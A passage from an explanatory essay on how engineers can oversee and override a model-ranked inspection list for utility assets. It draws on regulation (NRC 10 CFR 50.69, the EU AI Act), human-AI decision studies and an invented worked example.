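Applying it to a ranked list is difficult because reliability could mean several things. McDonnell and colleagues define it broadly, as few false and missed alarms, few wrong diagnoses and accurate forecasts. If we treat the top 100 assets in the invented network as predicted defects and the rest as predicted healthy, the model is wrong about 76 assets above the cut-off and 16 below it. It is right about the other 1,908, so its accuracy is 95.4%, which puts it in the band where the model decides and the engineer confirms. But its yield is 24% and its coverage is 60%, and either figure would put it in the lowest band, where the operator shouldn't use the model at all.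 A model that predicted no defects would be 98% accurate. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms and misses may need different treatment, but leave this to later work.

The top band is also harder to justify than it looks. Tan cites the standard statistical rule that if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model is more than 99% reliable therefore takes about 300 trials without an error. An operator with 100 inspections a year would need three years without an error, during which neither the model nor the equipment could change much.

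### A model that is confidently wrong

The framework has a more basic weakness when the model is wrong but its output shows no sign of uncertainty. In IBM's example of prediction, a model gives an engine a 99% probability of failing within six weeks, based on rising vibration. If a loose sensor were causing the rising readings, the model could produce the same 99%. Under the framework, if the model is usually right, the engineer would receive this result as a decision to confirm, without the supporting information that might reveal the loose sensor.

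The same can happen with a low score. The model in the invented network ranks an asset 640th because nothing in its data suggests a fault, and it has no access to the technician's report. More precise calculations wouldn't help, because they would still lack that information. McDonnell and colleagues list unmodelled phenomena as a source of uncertainty, and warn of the "great danger" of wrong decisions in situations the system wasn't designed for. But designers can't reliably quantify the uncertainty from something they haven't thought of.

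Averages hide this kind of error too. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 assets have a new type of joint that is not in the training data. A model that was wrong about all 50 and right about the rest would still be 97.5% reliable. The framework would then reduce the engineer's role across the whole network, including for the 50 assets where the engineer is most needed.

McDonnell and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping the source data available to users in every band. That helps an engineer who already has doubts, but one without them is unlikely to look, particularly given automation bias. Evidence they cite also supports keeping people more involved. In a 1999 study, blood-bank staff made correct decisions every time when the software offered hypotheses to weigh, but between 33% and 63% of decisions were wrong when staff couldn't question the software's decisions. This is one study of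 a task very unlike pipe inspection, but it is a reason to keep the evidence visible even when a model performs well.

The framework is therefore safer if high uncertainty gives the engineer more control but low uncertainty alone doesn't take control away. Before reducing the engineer's control, the operator would also need inspection results from the same kind of asset and some assurance that the input data are sound. Tan's test case, a computer analysis of part of an aircraft wing, followed this principle. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the analysis hadn't shown that they would stay stable on a finer mesh (the grid on which the software computes them), so the workflow referred the affected criteria to an engineer instead of passing them.

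### Why removing an inspection may need more authority than adding one

An operator might let one engineer add an asset to the inspection list but require a second engineer to agree before anyone removes or defers one. A mistaken removal is harder to detect than a needless addition. The crew soon reports a clean inspection if an added asset has no defect, but nobody inspects a removed asset, so the operator may learn of a defect only when the asset fails. The failure also usually costs more than an unnecessary visit.

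Fixed crew capacity complicates this rule because every addition defers another visit. If crews can make only 100 visits, adding the asset at rank 640 pushes out the one at rank 100. The operator could keep a few visits free for additions. Reserving ten would end the model's part of the list at rank 90, which is a real loss if the model is good, but the engineer could then act on a technician's report without having to justify removing another asset.

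If engineers need a manager's approval for every removal, they will leave doubtful assets on the list, and crews will waste visits on them. It makes sense to distinguish factual corrections from judgements. The engineer in the invented network should be able to remove the asset at rank 12 without approval, because the replacement report shows that the defective part is gone. But if the engineer wants to remove an asset because they believe the model exaggerates the risk, a second opinion is worth the delay.

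The law requires some inspections regardless of their risk score. Aviation authorities, for example, issue airworthiness directives, which require the owners of an aircraft type to inspect or repair it by a set time. The planner should schedule such inspections first and apply the ranking to the remaining capacity. If 15 of the 100 visits in the invented network were legally due, the cut-off would move from rank 100 to rank 85. Ranking the two kinds together would make a legally required inspection with a low score look like one an engineer could defer.

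### Expert panels in US nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have a formal procedure that lets engineers correct a model's ranking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created it in 2004 with the rule *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components*, known as 10 CFR 50.69. The plants use probabilistic risk assessment, which models how equipment failures could combine to cause a serious accident, and can calculate each component's importance from it. The rule lets a plant relax some requirements, including some for inspection and testing, for components of low safety significance.

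The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a panel to assign each component to one of four classes, so the model's ranking doesn't settle the class. The panel's members must know the plant and between them have expertise in at least risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. Neither a data team nor the maintenance department could fill the panel on its own. The plant needs the NRC's approval for its categorisation process before using it.

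A marked-up draft of NRC's *Inspection Procedure 37060* notes that many components do not appear explicitly in the risk assessment, so the panel must judge their importance by other means. The rule requires plants to categorise whole systems instead of selected components. On an ordinary inspection list, by contrast, the reviewing engineer may never see the assets the model ranked low.

The rule doesn't specify whether the panel may raise or lower a component's category, but it makes lowering one harder. The plant must document the basis for the category before removing any requirements. Under the draft procedure, when the panel rates a component low, it must demonstrate that defence in depth remains, meaning that the plant still has enough independent barriers against an accident. The industry's guidance, NEI 00-04, explicitly allows the panel to raise a component from low to high significance,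 but not to lower one that the main risk assessment of events inside the plant has rated high. The panel has more latitude when a high rating comes only from certain supplementary analyses.

Safety-related components in the low category still need periodic inspection and testing, and the plant must review its categories at least once every two refuelling outages. NRC inspectors sample the reasons behind several categorisations and pay particular attention to the low category, where a mistake would otherwise stay hidden.

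It is less certain whether the panels judge well. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in the National Law Review that the NRC questioned whether some of the questions that supplement the risk model were clear and rigorous enough. Industry representatives promised guidance on answering them and invited the regulator to watch panels at work. A panel of specialists is also too expensive to review every asset on an annual list. A water company could more realistically use a panel to decide which classes of asset the model may settle, and leave individual cases to a single engineer.

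### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

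Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output, so a veto arrangement could meet it if the engineer has the time and information to use the veto. Issuing the list automatically would be harder to defend where a wrong decision could endanger people, because an engineer who sees only the results can't reverse a deferral in time.

It is debatable whether any of this applies to a maintenance ranking. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its explanatory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, such as systems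 for monitoring water pressure.

A ranking that helps a water company spend its repair budget probably falls outside this description, because it doesn't directly protect anything, and engineers, crews and alarms can catch a problem before a wrong score leads to an injury. A ranking that replaces fixed inspections of gas mains is more likely to fall within it, because a wrongly low score could leave a dangerous leak undiscovered. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A list used as information fits that exemption much better than one that issues work orders by itself.

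Article 6 also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with examples of uses that are and aren't high-risk. The Act's list doesn't name maintenance rankings, so an operator should compare its system with those examples before relying on either reading.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed operators' duties under the original Act. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law.

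### Green's objection

Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. He argued that the policies nevertheless make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to the human in charge. Responsibility for the algorithm's mistakes then shifts from those who chose it to the person who failed to catch them.

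A maintenance manager might buy a model that nobody has tested on the company's own assets, and reassure the board that an engineer signs every list. The engineer gets one day to review 100 assets. If an asset on the list turns out not to have needed a visit, or one left off it fails, the engineer is blamed for having signed the list.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the agency adopted the algorithm.

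Imperfect oversight can still catch errors. In Manzey's first experiment, more than half of the participants with an aid did not follow its wrong diagnosis. Removing the participants because they are fallible would have let every error through. This is a good reason to keep a reviewer once a model is in use, but it doesn't resolve Green's complaint that the promise of a reviewer helped get a bad model adopted.

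Another reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), propose that overseers need enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. An engineer who had a veto but couldn't see inspection reports would lack adequate access to the facts. An operator can check for these conditions, but meeting them on paper doesn't prove that the engineer catches errors.

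Green's argument also fits the ranking of water pipes less well than the government decisions he wrote about, where people may disagree about whether an algorithm should make a certain kind of decision at all. Few people object in principle to ranking pipes, and crews can dig one up to see whether the model was right. An operator can therefore meet much of Green's demand for evidence at modest cost, by comparing what crews find with and without the engineer's changes. Tan writes that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness", so until the operator has made that comparison, the engineer's signature establishes only who is responsible for the list.

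## Presenting the list so that an engineer can check it

An engineer checking an inspection list needs more than asset numbers in ranked order. With only those, the engineer has to accept the order or reconstruct it from the files. The table shows part of a fuller list for the invented network, with made-up figures.

| Rank | Chance of a defect | Likely range | Newest record used | Missing inputs | Main reason for the score |
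|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35% | 25–45% | 3 months old | None | Contains a part that often fails |
| 100 | 6.1% | 2–15% | 1 month old | None | Two repairs since 2023 |
| 101 | 6.0% | 4–9% | 1 month old | None | Age |
| 640 | 1.0% | 0.5–2% | 4 months old | Technicians' reports | No repairs on record |

A column is worth including if it helps the engineer catch a particular error. Every extra column takes time to read, and an engineer with less than five minutes per asset has little time to spare.

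### A rank or a score with its uncertainty

Ranks alone don't show how much assets differ in their estimated chance of a defect. The first two assets on the list might have scores of 70% and 45%, while those at ranks 100 and 101 differ by a tenth of a percentage point. An engineer who sees the scores is less likely to defend a difference in rank that means almost nothing. Showing a range around each score also helps engineers avoid treating a guess as a measurement. The true chance for the asset at rank 100 could be anywhere from 2% to 15%, perhaps because crews have inspected few similar assets. In that case, a crew's firm opinion about the asset deserves more weight than the score.

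Labels such as "high risk" can mislead even more than ranks. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, 2026) describes a model that sorts Scania trucks into five classes. On the test data, it put 3,052 trucks in the top class, and 2,928 of them were healthy. Checking them all may be worthwhile if a breakdown costs far more than a check. But an engineer who saw only the label could easily assume that most of these trucks were about to fail, when only 4% had any coming failure. Printing each label's past yield beside it would prevent this.

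Experiments on showing a model's confidence have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence level followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found no significant difference between people who saw an AI's explanations and people who also saw a notice when its confidence was low. A confidence figure also doesn't reveal a problem like the loose sensor, and a narrow range may make people more likely to believe a wrong score. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a study of 72 people whose trust rose with the AI's displayed scores.

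### One total or its components

A risk score of 5,000 euros can come from a 1% chance of a failure that costs 500,000 euros or from a 10% chance of one that costs 50,000. If the list shows both the probability and the cost, an engineer can catch a wrong cost estimate. Few people can tell whether a probability of 1% should be 2%, but a local engineer may well know that the hospital on a supply line moved out last year.

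Showing the components of a score doesn't by itself make people check more. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Some participants saw one overall matching score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. In each task the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants with separate ratings spent longer on the overview page (181 seconds against 106 in the first task), but they didn't open significantly more detail pages or choose significantly better applicants.

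Showing the components of a recommendation can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cases so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants who saw that the sources agreed followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing that the sources disagreed made no difference to their decisions.

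This experiment applies most directly to models that estimate the same thing in two ways, for example from vibration readings and from repair records. Probability and consequence measure different things, so they can't agree or disagree the way two such estimates can. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict, and explaining what a conflict means for the system's reliability. On an inspection list, a note might say that an asset ranks 40th on the readings and 900th on the records, and that crews have found defects in 12% of such cases. Agreement might be a good sign in a real network, but the operator would have to confirm that from its own inspection results.

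### How old and how complete the data are

A column showing the date of the newest record behind each score helps an engineer catch commission errors caused by stale records. For the asset at rank 12, that record is three months old, so the engineer has a reason to look for later work, such as last month's replacement. The planner's software could also compare the dates and mark every asset with a work order newer than the model's data. If it marked eight of the 100 assets, the engineer could start with those.

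Showing which inputs are missing helps engineers catch omission errors. The low score and narrow range of the asset at rank 640 look reassuring unless the engineer can see that the model doesn't use technicians' reports. Pashami and colleagues list noise, missing information and explicit bias among the common problems in industrial data. Operators often fill gaps with assumptions, as the Syracuse researchers did when they dated pipes by the age of nearby houses. A list should mark such values as assumed, so that an engineer who knows a street got new mains in 1995 can correct a "pipe age" of 100 years.

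The engineer also has to be able to see this information without searching for it. In the hiring experiment, the dashboard underrated one applicant because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover this only by leaving the overview page, and they could finish the task without doing so.

### Reasons for the score

Dimidov argues that engineers and fleet managers need to understand the reasoning behind each maintenance suggestion, and many researchers agree. According to Pashami and colleagues, explanations could help maintenance staff find the affected component, judge how serious the problem is, choose a repair or understand the cause, but there is no consensus on which types of explanation help with these tasks. Someone who reviews an inspection list also needs to recognise when a score is wrong.

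*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) tested whether explanations help with that in a simulated maintenance task. The participants were 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto. In each trial, a student had to decide whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. The software showed its own estimate, sensor graphs and a table of probabilities. The researchers trained the students to work out the answer themselves by reading five sensor values, comparing each with a threshold and averaging the resulting probabilities.

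Each student completed 48 trials in four blocks of 12, with a different display in each block. One display gave no explanation. Another showed feature weights, which are numbers indicating how much each of the five readings contributed to the estimate. A third showed decision rules, which are if-then statements with the thresholds, and the last showed both weights and rules. The software's estimate was wrong in eight trials, two in each block. In four of these it used readings that the company's rules didn't allow, and in the other four it gave too much weight to an unreliable reading.

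None of the displays had a statistically significant effect on how often students judged the component correctly (*p* = 0.15), accepted correct estimates (*p* = 0.12) or rejected wrong ones (*p* = 0.83), or on their trust, workload, confidence or response times. Feature weights came closest to helping, with the odds of a correct judgement about 1.5 times as high as with no explanation (*p* = 0.06).

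This result is weak evidence that explanations don't help people catch errors, because each of the 24 students saw only two errors with each display, for a total of 48 chances to catch an error per display. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues estimate that feature weights multiplied the odds of rejecting a wrong estimate by 1.43, and their standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4. If students rejected half of the wrong estimates without an explanation, the data would be compatible with a rejection rate anywhere from 37% to 77% with feature weights, so the experiment could have missed a large benefit or a moderate harm.

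The explanations may also have had little to add, because the students already had a complete procedure for finding the right answer. An engineer looking at a risk score for a buried pipe has no such procedure. The researchers had also cut the model's inputs from 68 to five for each component to make the task manageable, and they acknowledge that people might benefit more from explanations of a less restricted model.

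### An industrial inspection where explanations helped

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in 200 images of circuit boards within 35 minutes. Every worker had a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also had a heatmap that highlighted where the AI suspected a defect. Workers with the heatmap had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faultless and on defective boards) of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for those without it, and took no longer over each image.

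The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy rose again, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the heatmap didn't help the radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers who followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers who overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
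| Radiologists who followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists who overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

(The percentages are average shares of predictions, not of people.)

A likely reason for the difference is that the workers could verify the heatmap more easily than the radiologists could. A worker can compare a highlighted spot with the picture of the faultless board and see at once whether a component is missing, whereas a radiologist looking at a highlighted patch of lung still has to make a difficult judgement. Senoner and colleagues didn't test this, but Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance on an AI depended more on whether they could verify its claims independently than on whether it gave explanations.

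Written reasons have a poorer record. The 2025 survey cites an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled tutors and lay participants whether the suggestions came as labels, written reasons or highlighted passages. Tutors followed wrong suggestions less than lay participants did in most conditions, but not when the AI gave only written reasons. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed wrong advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions, cites studies linking more elaborate explanations to over-reliance.

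A list for pipes or power lines should give reasons that an engineer can look up. For example, the reason for inspecting a pipe could be "Two leaks within 50 metres, in March 2024 and January 2026", with links to the work orders. An engineer who opens them might find that one of the leaks was on a different main. If the reason is instead "Nearby leaks: weight 0.31", which describes the model's arithmetic, the engineer has no way to tell whether 0.31 is right.

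### When a simpler model is worth its lower accuracy

Some models are simple enough for an engineer to follow directly, but they are often less accurate. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, work out when such a model can still save as much money. They start from the condition for any predictive model to pay for itself. If *m* is the cost of maintenance and *f* the cost of a failure, and the operator carries out maintenance on every flagged asset, then the model saves money when

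*m* / *f* < yield

In the invented network, where the yield is 24%, maintenance would have to cost less than 24% of a failure. That is too strict for an inspection list, because a crew that finds nothing doesn't carry out a repair. Hughes and colleagues give a second version for this case, in which λ is the cost of an inspection as a share of the cost of maintenance:

*m* / *f* < defects found / (defects found + λ × clean inspections)

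If an inspection costs a tenth of a repair, the limit is 24 / (24 + 0.1 × 76), or 76%. A list can therefore easily pay for itself even if many of its inspections find no fault.

An interpretable model has to make up for the defects it misses, and the paper assumes that it does so by making maintenance cheaper, for example because the crew knows what to repair. Suppose a failure costs 10,000 euros, a repair 2,000 and an inspection that finds nothing 200, and every undetected defect causes a failure. In 100 inspections, the original model finds 24 defects and saves 24 × 8,000 − 76 × 200 = 176,800 euros. An interpretable model that finds 20 saves 20 × 8,000 − 80 × 200 = 144,000 euros. To close the gap of 32,800 euros, its explanations would have to cut the 56,000 euros spent on repairs and clean inspections by 59%. If a failure cost 20,000 euros, the gap would be 72,800 euros, which is more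 than the 56,000 euros that cheaper maintenance could save.

Hughes and colleagues find the same pattern in simulated data on 300 components. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, explanations had to reduce the cost of maintenance by 37% for the interpretable model to match the more accurate one. When maintenance cost less than 22% as much as a failure, no reduction was enough. The cost of maintenance also has an upper limit, because a model with more false alarms loses money once maintenance is expensive enough.

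Their calculation leaves out the benefit that matters most to a reviewing engineer, catching wrong scores. If the simpler model's reasons helped the engineer replace four useless visits with four that found defects, that model would match the more accurate one without making any repair cheaper. The Toronto experiment gives an operator no reason to expect this, so it would need its own trial. Often the operator can have both accuracy and explanations, because software can add explanations to an accurate model afterwards, as it did in the Siemens factory. But these explanations are approximations, and Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they can be unreliable.

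### Near-ties at the cut-off

The assets ranked 100 and 101 differ by a tenth of a percentage point in their predicted probability of a defect, and that difference determines which one gets a visit. An operator that made a thousand such choices by rank would find about one more defect than one that always chose the lower-ranked asset. A line drawn between the two assets hides how small the difference is, and the engineer may reject a good reason to visit the lower-ranked one because "it didn't make the list".

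The list could instead show ranks 91 to 110 as a group of 20 assets, from which the engineer would pick ten for the last visits. The engineer would use information that the model lacks, such as a crew's comment, a planned road closure or another job on the same street. The right size for the group depends on the scores. If the chance of a defect fell from 9% at rank 95 to 3% at rank 105, a group of 20 would be too large. The engineer would have only ten extra assets to read about, and the grouping would help them catch omission errors just below the cut-off.

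### Assets the model could not score

An asset may have no score because its installation record is missing, its sensor is dead or the model has never covered its type. If the software leaves the asset out of the ranking, the engineer won't notice it is missing from a list of 2,000. If the software substitutes average values, the asset gets an ordinary-looking rank, probably below the cut-off, as 95% of the network is.

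A separate list of the assets the model could not score, with their number at the top and the reason each was not scored, prevents the engineer from mistaking a lack of data for a lack of defects. If 30 of 2,000 assets had no usable records, the engineer could recognise that three of them supply a hospital and ask for those to be inspected, or have somebody find the missing records. A rising count would also alert the model owner to a broken data feed.

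### Warnings about errors and responsibility

An operator could also print a warning on the list. Kupfer and colleagues tested two kinds of warning in their hiring experiment. One group of participants read that similar systems make errors and that they should verify the dashboard's assessment. A second group read that European data protection law made them responsible for verifying it and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. A control group read only how the dashboard worked.

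The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, participants who read it opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group. In the second task, they spent 32 seconds on the applicants' interview transcripts, compared with 15 in the control group. Most other measures also showed more checking, but the differences were not statistically significant. The notice about responsibility did not significantly increase checking, although participants who read it reported feeling more responsible.

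Neither text led to significantly better choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. People who checked more tended to choose better, but that may be because they were more conscientious or able. The group that read about errors rated its decisions more highly than the control group rated its own, although its choices were no better. A general warning could therefore leave an engineer more confident without making the list safer.

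A specific warning, such as "Last year, six of the 100 listed assets had out-of-date part records", might work better because it gives engineers something to look for, though this experiment didn't test one. Asking engineers to sign a statement of responsibility seems unlikely to improve their checking.

### Asking for the engineer's judgement first

All of these displays show the model's answer from the start, which encourages anchoring. In judgement-first review, the engineer lists the assets they are worried about before seeing any ranks, then compares their list with the model's.

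Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test of the idea, an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

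When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it in 48% of cases with these designs, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared immediately. They chose the right ingredient in 27% of cases instead of 8%. People without AI chose correctly in 49% of cases on the same questions, so the designs removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs didn't improve accuracy (57% against 56%). The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for slowing people down than for asking for their answer first.

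*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested judgement-first review with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results at once, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI contradicted their diagnosis, they rarely revised it and were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion. Judgement-first review thus protected the radiologists from the AI's errors partly by making them ignore it, which is a poor trade-off when the AI is more accurate than they are, as it was here.

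People are more willing to change an answer they weren't sure of. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 82% of cases when they were least confident in their own, and in 36% when they were most confident. The analysis covers only 27 people, but it suggests that engineers should note how sure they are about each asset they name. The operator would then know which disagreements need a second person.

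### A shortlist of 15 against the top 100

Suppose the engineer in the invented network spends an hour reading crew reports and test results and names 15 assets of concern. Nine of them are in the model's top 100.

| Invented network | In the top 100 | Below rank 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the engineer's shortlist | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Not on the shortlist | 91 | 1,894 | 1,985 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

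On average, a random shortlist would share less than one asset with the top 100, so the engineer and the model clearly respond to some of the same signs. But both rely on the operator's work orders and may make the same mistakes, so the nine assets still need a check.

The comparison is most useful for the six assets below the cut-off. The engineer named one, at rank 640, because of the technician's report and now adds it to the list. A crew has seen corrosion on another, at rank 104. Two more have low scores because crews repaired them in spring, which the engineer had forgotten, so the scores correct the engineer's mistake. The last two have a bad reputation from years ago but no recent evidence against them, and the engineer leaves them off the list.

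An added asset only has to be a better choice than the asset it displaces. Near the cut-off, that means a chance of a defect above about 6%, even though the average for assets on the list is 24%.

The engineer should also look at high-ranked assets that they didn't name. The top 100 includes 91 of these, far too many to treat as errors, but the asset at rank 12 stands out. The engineer asks why it ranks so high, opens the file and finds the replacement report. Removing the asset frees a visit for the one at rank 640, and the asset at rank 104 takes the place of the one at rank 100. The engineer writes down the reasons for each change.

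The method can't find defects in assets that neither the engineer nor the model picked. At least ten of the 16 defects below the cut-off must be in these 1,894 assets.

Judgement-first review took the radiologists no longer, but they had to examine every X-ray anyway. An engineer has the extra work of producing a shortlist from 2,000 assets. If the shortlist takes an hour and the six disagreements take ten minutes each, an eight-hour day leaves six hours for the 100 listed assets, or 3.6 minutes each instead of 4.8. An operator that wants judgement-first review and the full 4.8 minutes per asset has to pay for about two more hours.

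Engineers may also dislike the shortlist. The radiologists who diagnosed first rated the AI as less useful, and participants in the meal experiment found the designs that slowed them down to be more complex. Those designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't. An operator could make the shortlist easier to accept by keeping it short and showing engineers afterwards which of their choices were right.

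The shortlist is independent only if the engineer doesn't already know the ranks. Scores for buried pipes may change little from year to year, and an engineer who reviewed last year's list will remember many of the assets near the top. Crew supervisors who never see the ranking could write the shortlist instead, and the engineer could compare it with the model's list.

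## Overriding the ranking and recording why

The engineer in the invented network had a replacement report and a technician's report to support moving a planned visit from the asset at rank 12 to the asset at rank 640. Other overrides come from habit, convenience or a general distrust of the model. The final list doesn't show these differences, so an operator that wants to know which overrides help has to ask engineers for their reason each time. It should ask before the crew leaves, because the inspection result may influence a reason given afterwards.

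### Grounds for an override

An engineer may have information that the model lacks, such as a strange noise from the asset at rank 640. The evidence can be anything somebody saw, heard or measured, preferably recorded with the date and that person's name. It has to be specific to the asset and missing from the model's inputs. "That street always gives trouble" usually doesn't qualify, because a model trained on past breaks already includes the street's history. An engineer who is unsure can ask the model owner whether the model already uses the information.

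If the model used a wrong record, the evidence for the override is a better record, such as the replacement report for the asset at rank 12. The engineer should also get that wrong record corrected in the database, or the asset will be back near the top of the next list. Once the model owner has rescored the asset with the right data, the override may no longer be necessary.

Sometimes the engineer accepts the model's probability but thinks the model undervalues the consequence of a failure. The engineer then needs evidence of what a failure would do, such as a current map of the customers on a supply line, rather than reports on the asset's condition, and should estimate the cost in euros. If a new clinic raises the cost of a failure from 50,000 to 400,000 euros, an asset with a 1% probability of failure should score 4,000 instead of 500, and anyone can look up where 4,000 would rank. If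 that is still below the cut-off, the clinic isn't a sufficient reason to add the asset. Engineers will need to override the ranking for this reason more often when the list is sorted by probability alone.

Access and bundling are reasons to override the ranking that don't depend on the asset's condition. For example, a crew may be unable to reach a valve under a flooded road, or a crew already digging in a street may be able to inspect the neighbouring pipe with an extra half hour of work. The evidence is a closure notice or the planner's estimate of the hours saved. These reasons can justify moving an inspection to another date, but rarely cancelling it.

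The last ground for an override is plain disagreement, where the engineer thinks the model is wrong but has no evidence to attach. The engineer may be right, since experienced people notice things they can't easily put into words. Instead of evidence, the operator can ask for a prediction, such as "30% chance of a defect", and compare a few dozen predictions with the inspection results. The override form should list disagreement as its own option. An engineer who can choose only among the other four grounds will present a hunch as a fact, and the operator will then misjudge how useful facts are as grounds for an override.

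### The procedure and the record

Every added visit displaces another, so the engineer records both changes together, chooses the main reason for each and attaches the evidence. A second engineer reviews any removal or deferral based on judgement rather than a factual correction. The planner then changes the work orders and enters the result when the crew reports back. The table shows three invented entries.

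| Field | Removal | Addition | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Rank 12 | Rank 640 | Rank 57 |
| Direction | Remove | Add | Defer |
| Ground | Wrong record | Fact the model lacks | Access |
| Evidence | Replacement report | Technician's report of a noise | Road closure notice |
| Name | Reviewing engineer | Reviewing engineer | Reviewing engineer, second engineer |
| Expiry date | None | None | 1 June |
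| Later result | Not inspected | Defect found | Not yet known |

A real record would give the asset number alongside the rank, because ranks change with every run of the model. It should take only a minute or two to fill in, so that a busy engineer doesn't accept the list just to avoid the paperwork.

A deferral without an expiry date effectively removes the asset from the list. When a deferral expires, the asset should return to the list unless an engineer renews the deferral with current evidence. An operator can also cap the total wait. PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, does this for its own inspections (*RRIM Documentation 2025*, 2025). It sorts pipeline systems into three risk tiers, each with a maximum time since the last inspection, and gives priority to the systems with the least time remaining. If the limits were three years for the top tier and seven for the bottom one (invented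 figures), a bottom-tier system inspected six years ago would have one year left, so it would come before a top-tier system inspected one year ago, which would have two.

Model owners also need to record the reasons for their own decisions. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2017 that PHMSA officials had used professional judgement to build their ranking model but had not documented key decisions about its threat factors, weights and tier thresholds. An engineer who disagrees with a weight can hardly argue against it if nobody knows why it was chosen.

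*Analytics with a Side of Discretion*, a Government Technology opinion piece on restaurant inspections, called for "documented exceptions" when Boston and Chicago were first experimenting with algorithms. Boston later ran a pilot without documented exceptions, which remains one of the best studies of what inspectors do when they can depart from a list.

### The Boston restaurant pilot

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated the pilot in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. A 2022 draft of the study by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, under the same title, gives the detailed figures. Boston had 20 to 30 restaurant inspectors, who had to visit every restaurant in their district at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them. The inspectors chose where to go, and their main task was to find the restaurants that posed the greatest risk to public health. Each violation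 counted for one, two or five points, with standing water worth one and insufficient refrigeration five.

For eight weeks in early 2016, the city compared three ways of choosing restaurants to inspect. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own district in the order they intended to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections. A more elaborate algorithm, which was a winner of a public contest, used a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It also used data from the review site Yelp, including ratings, prices and review text.

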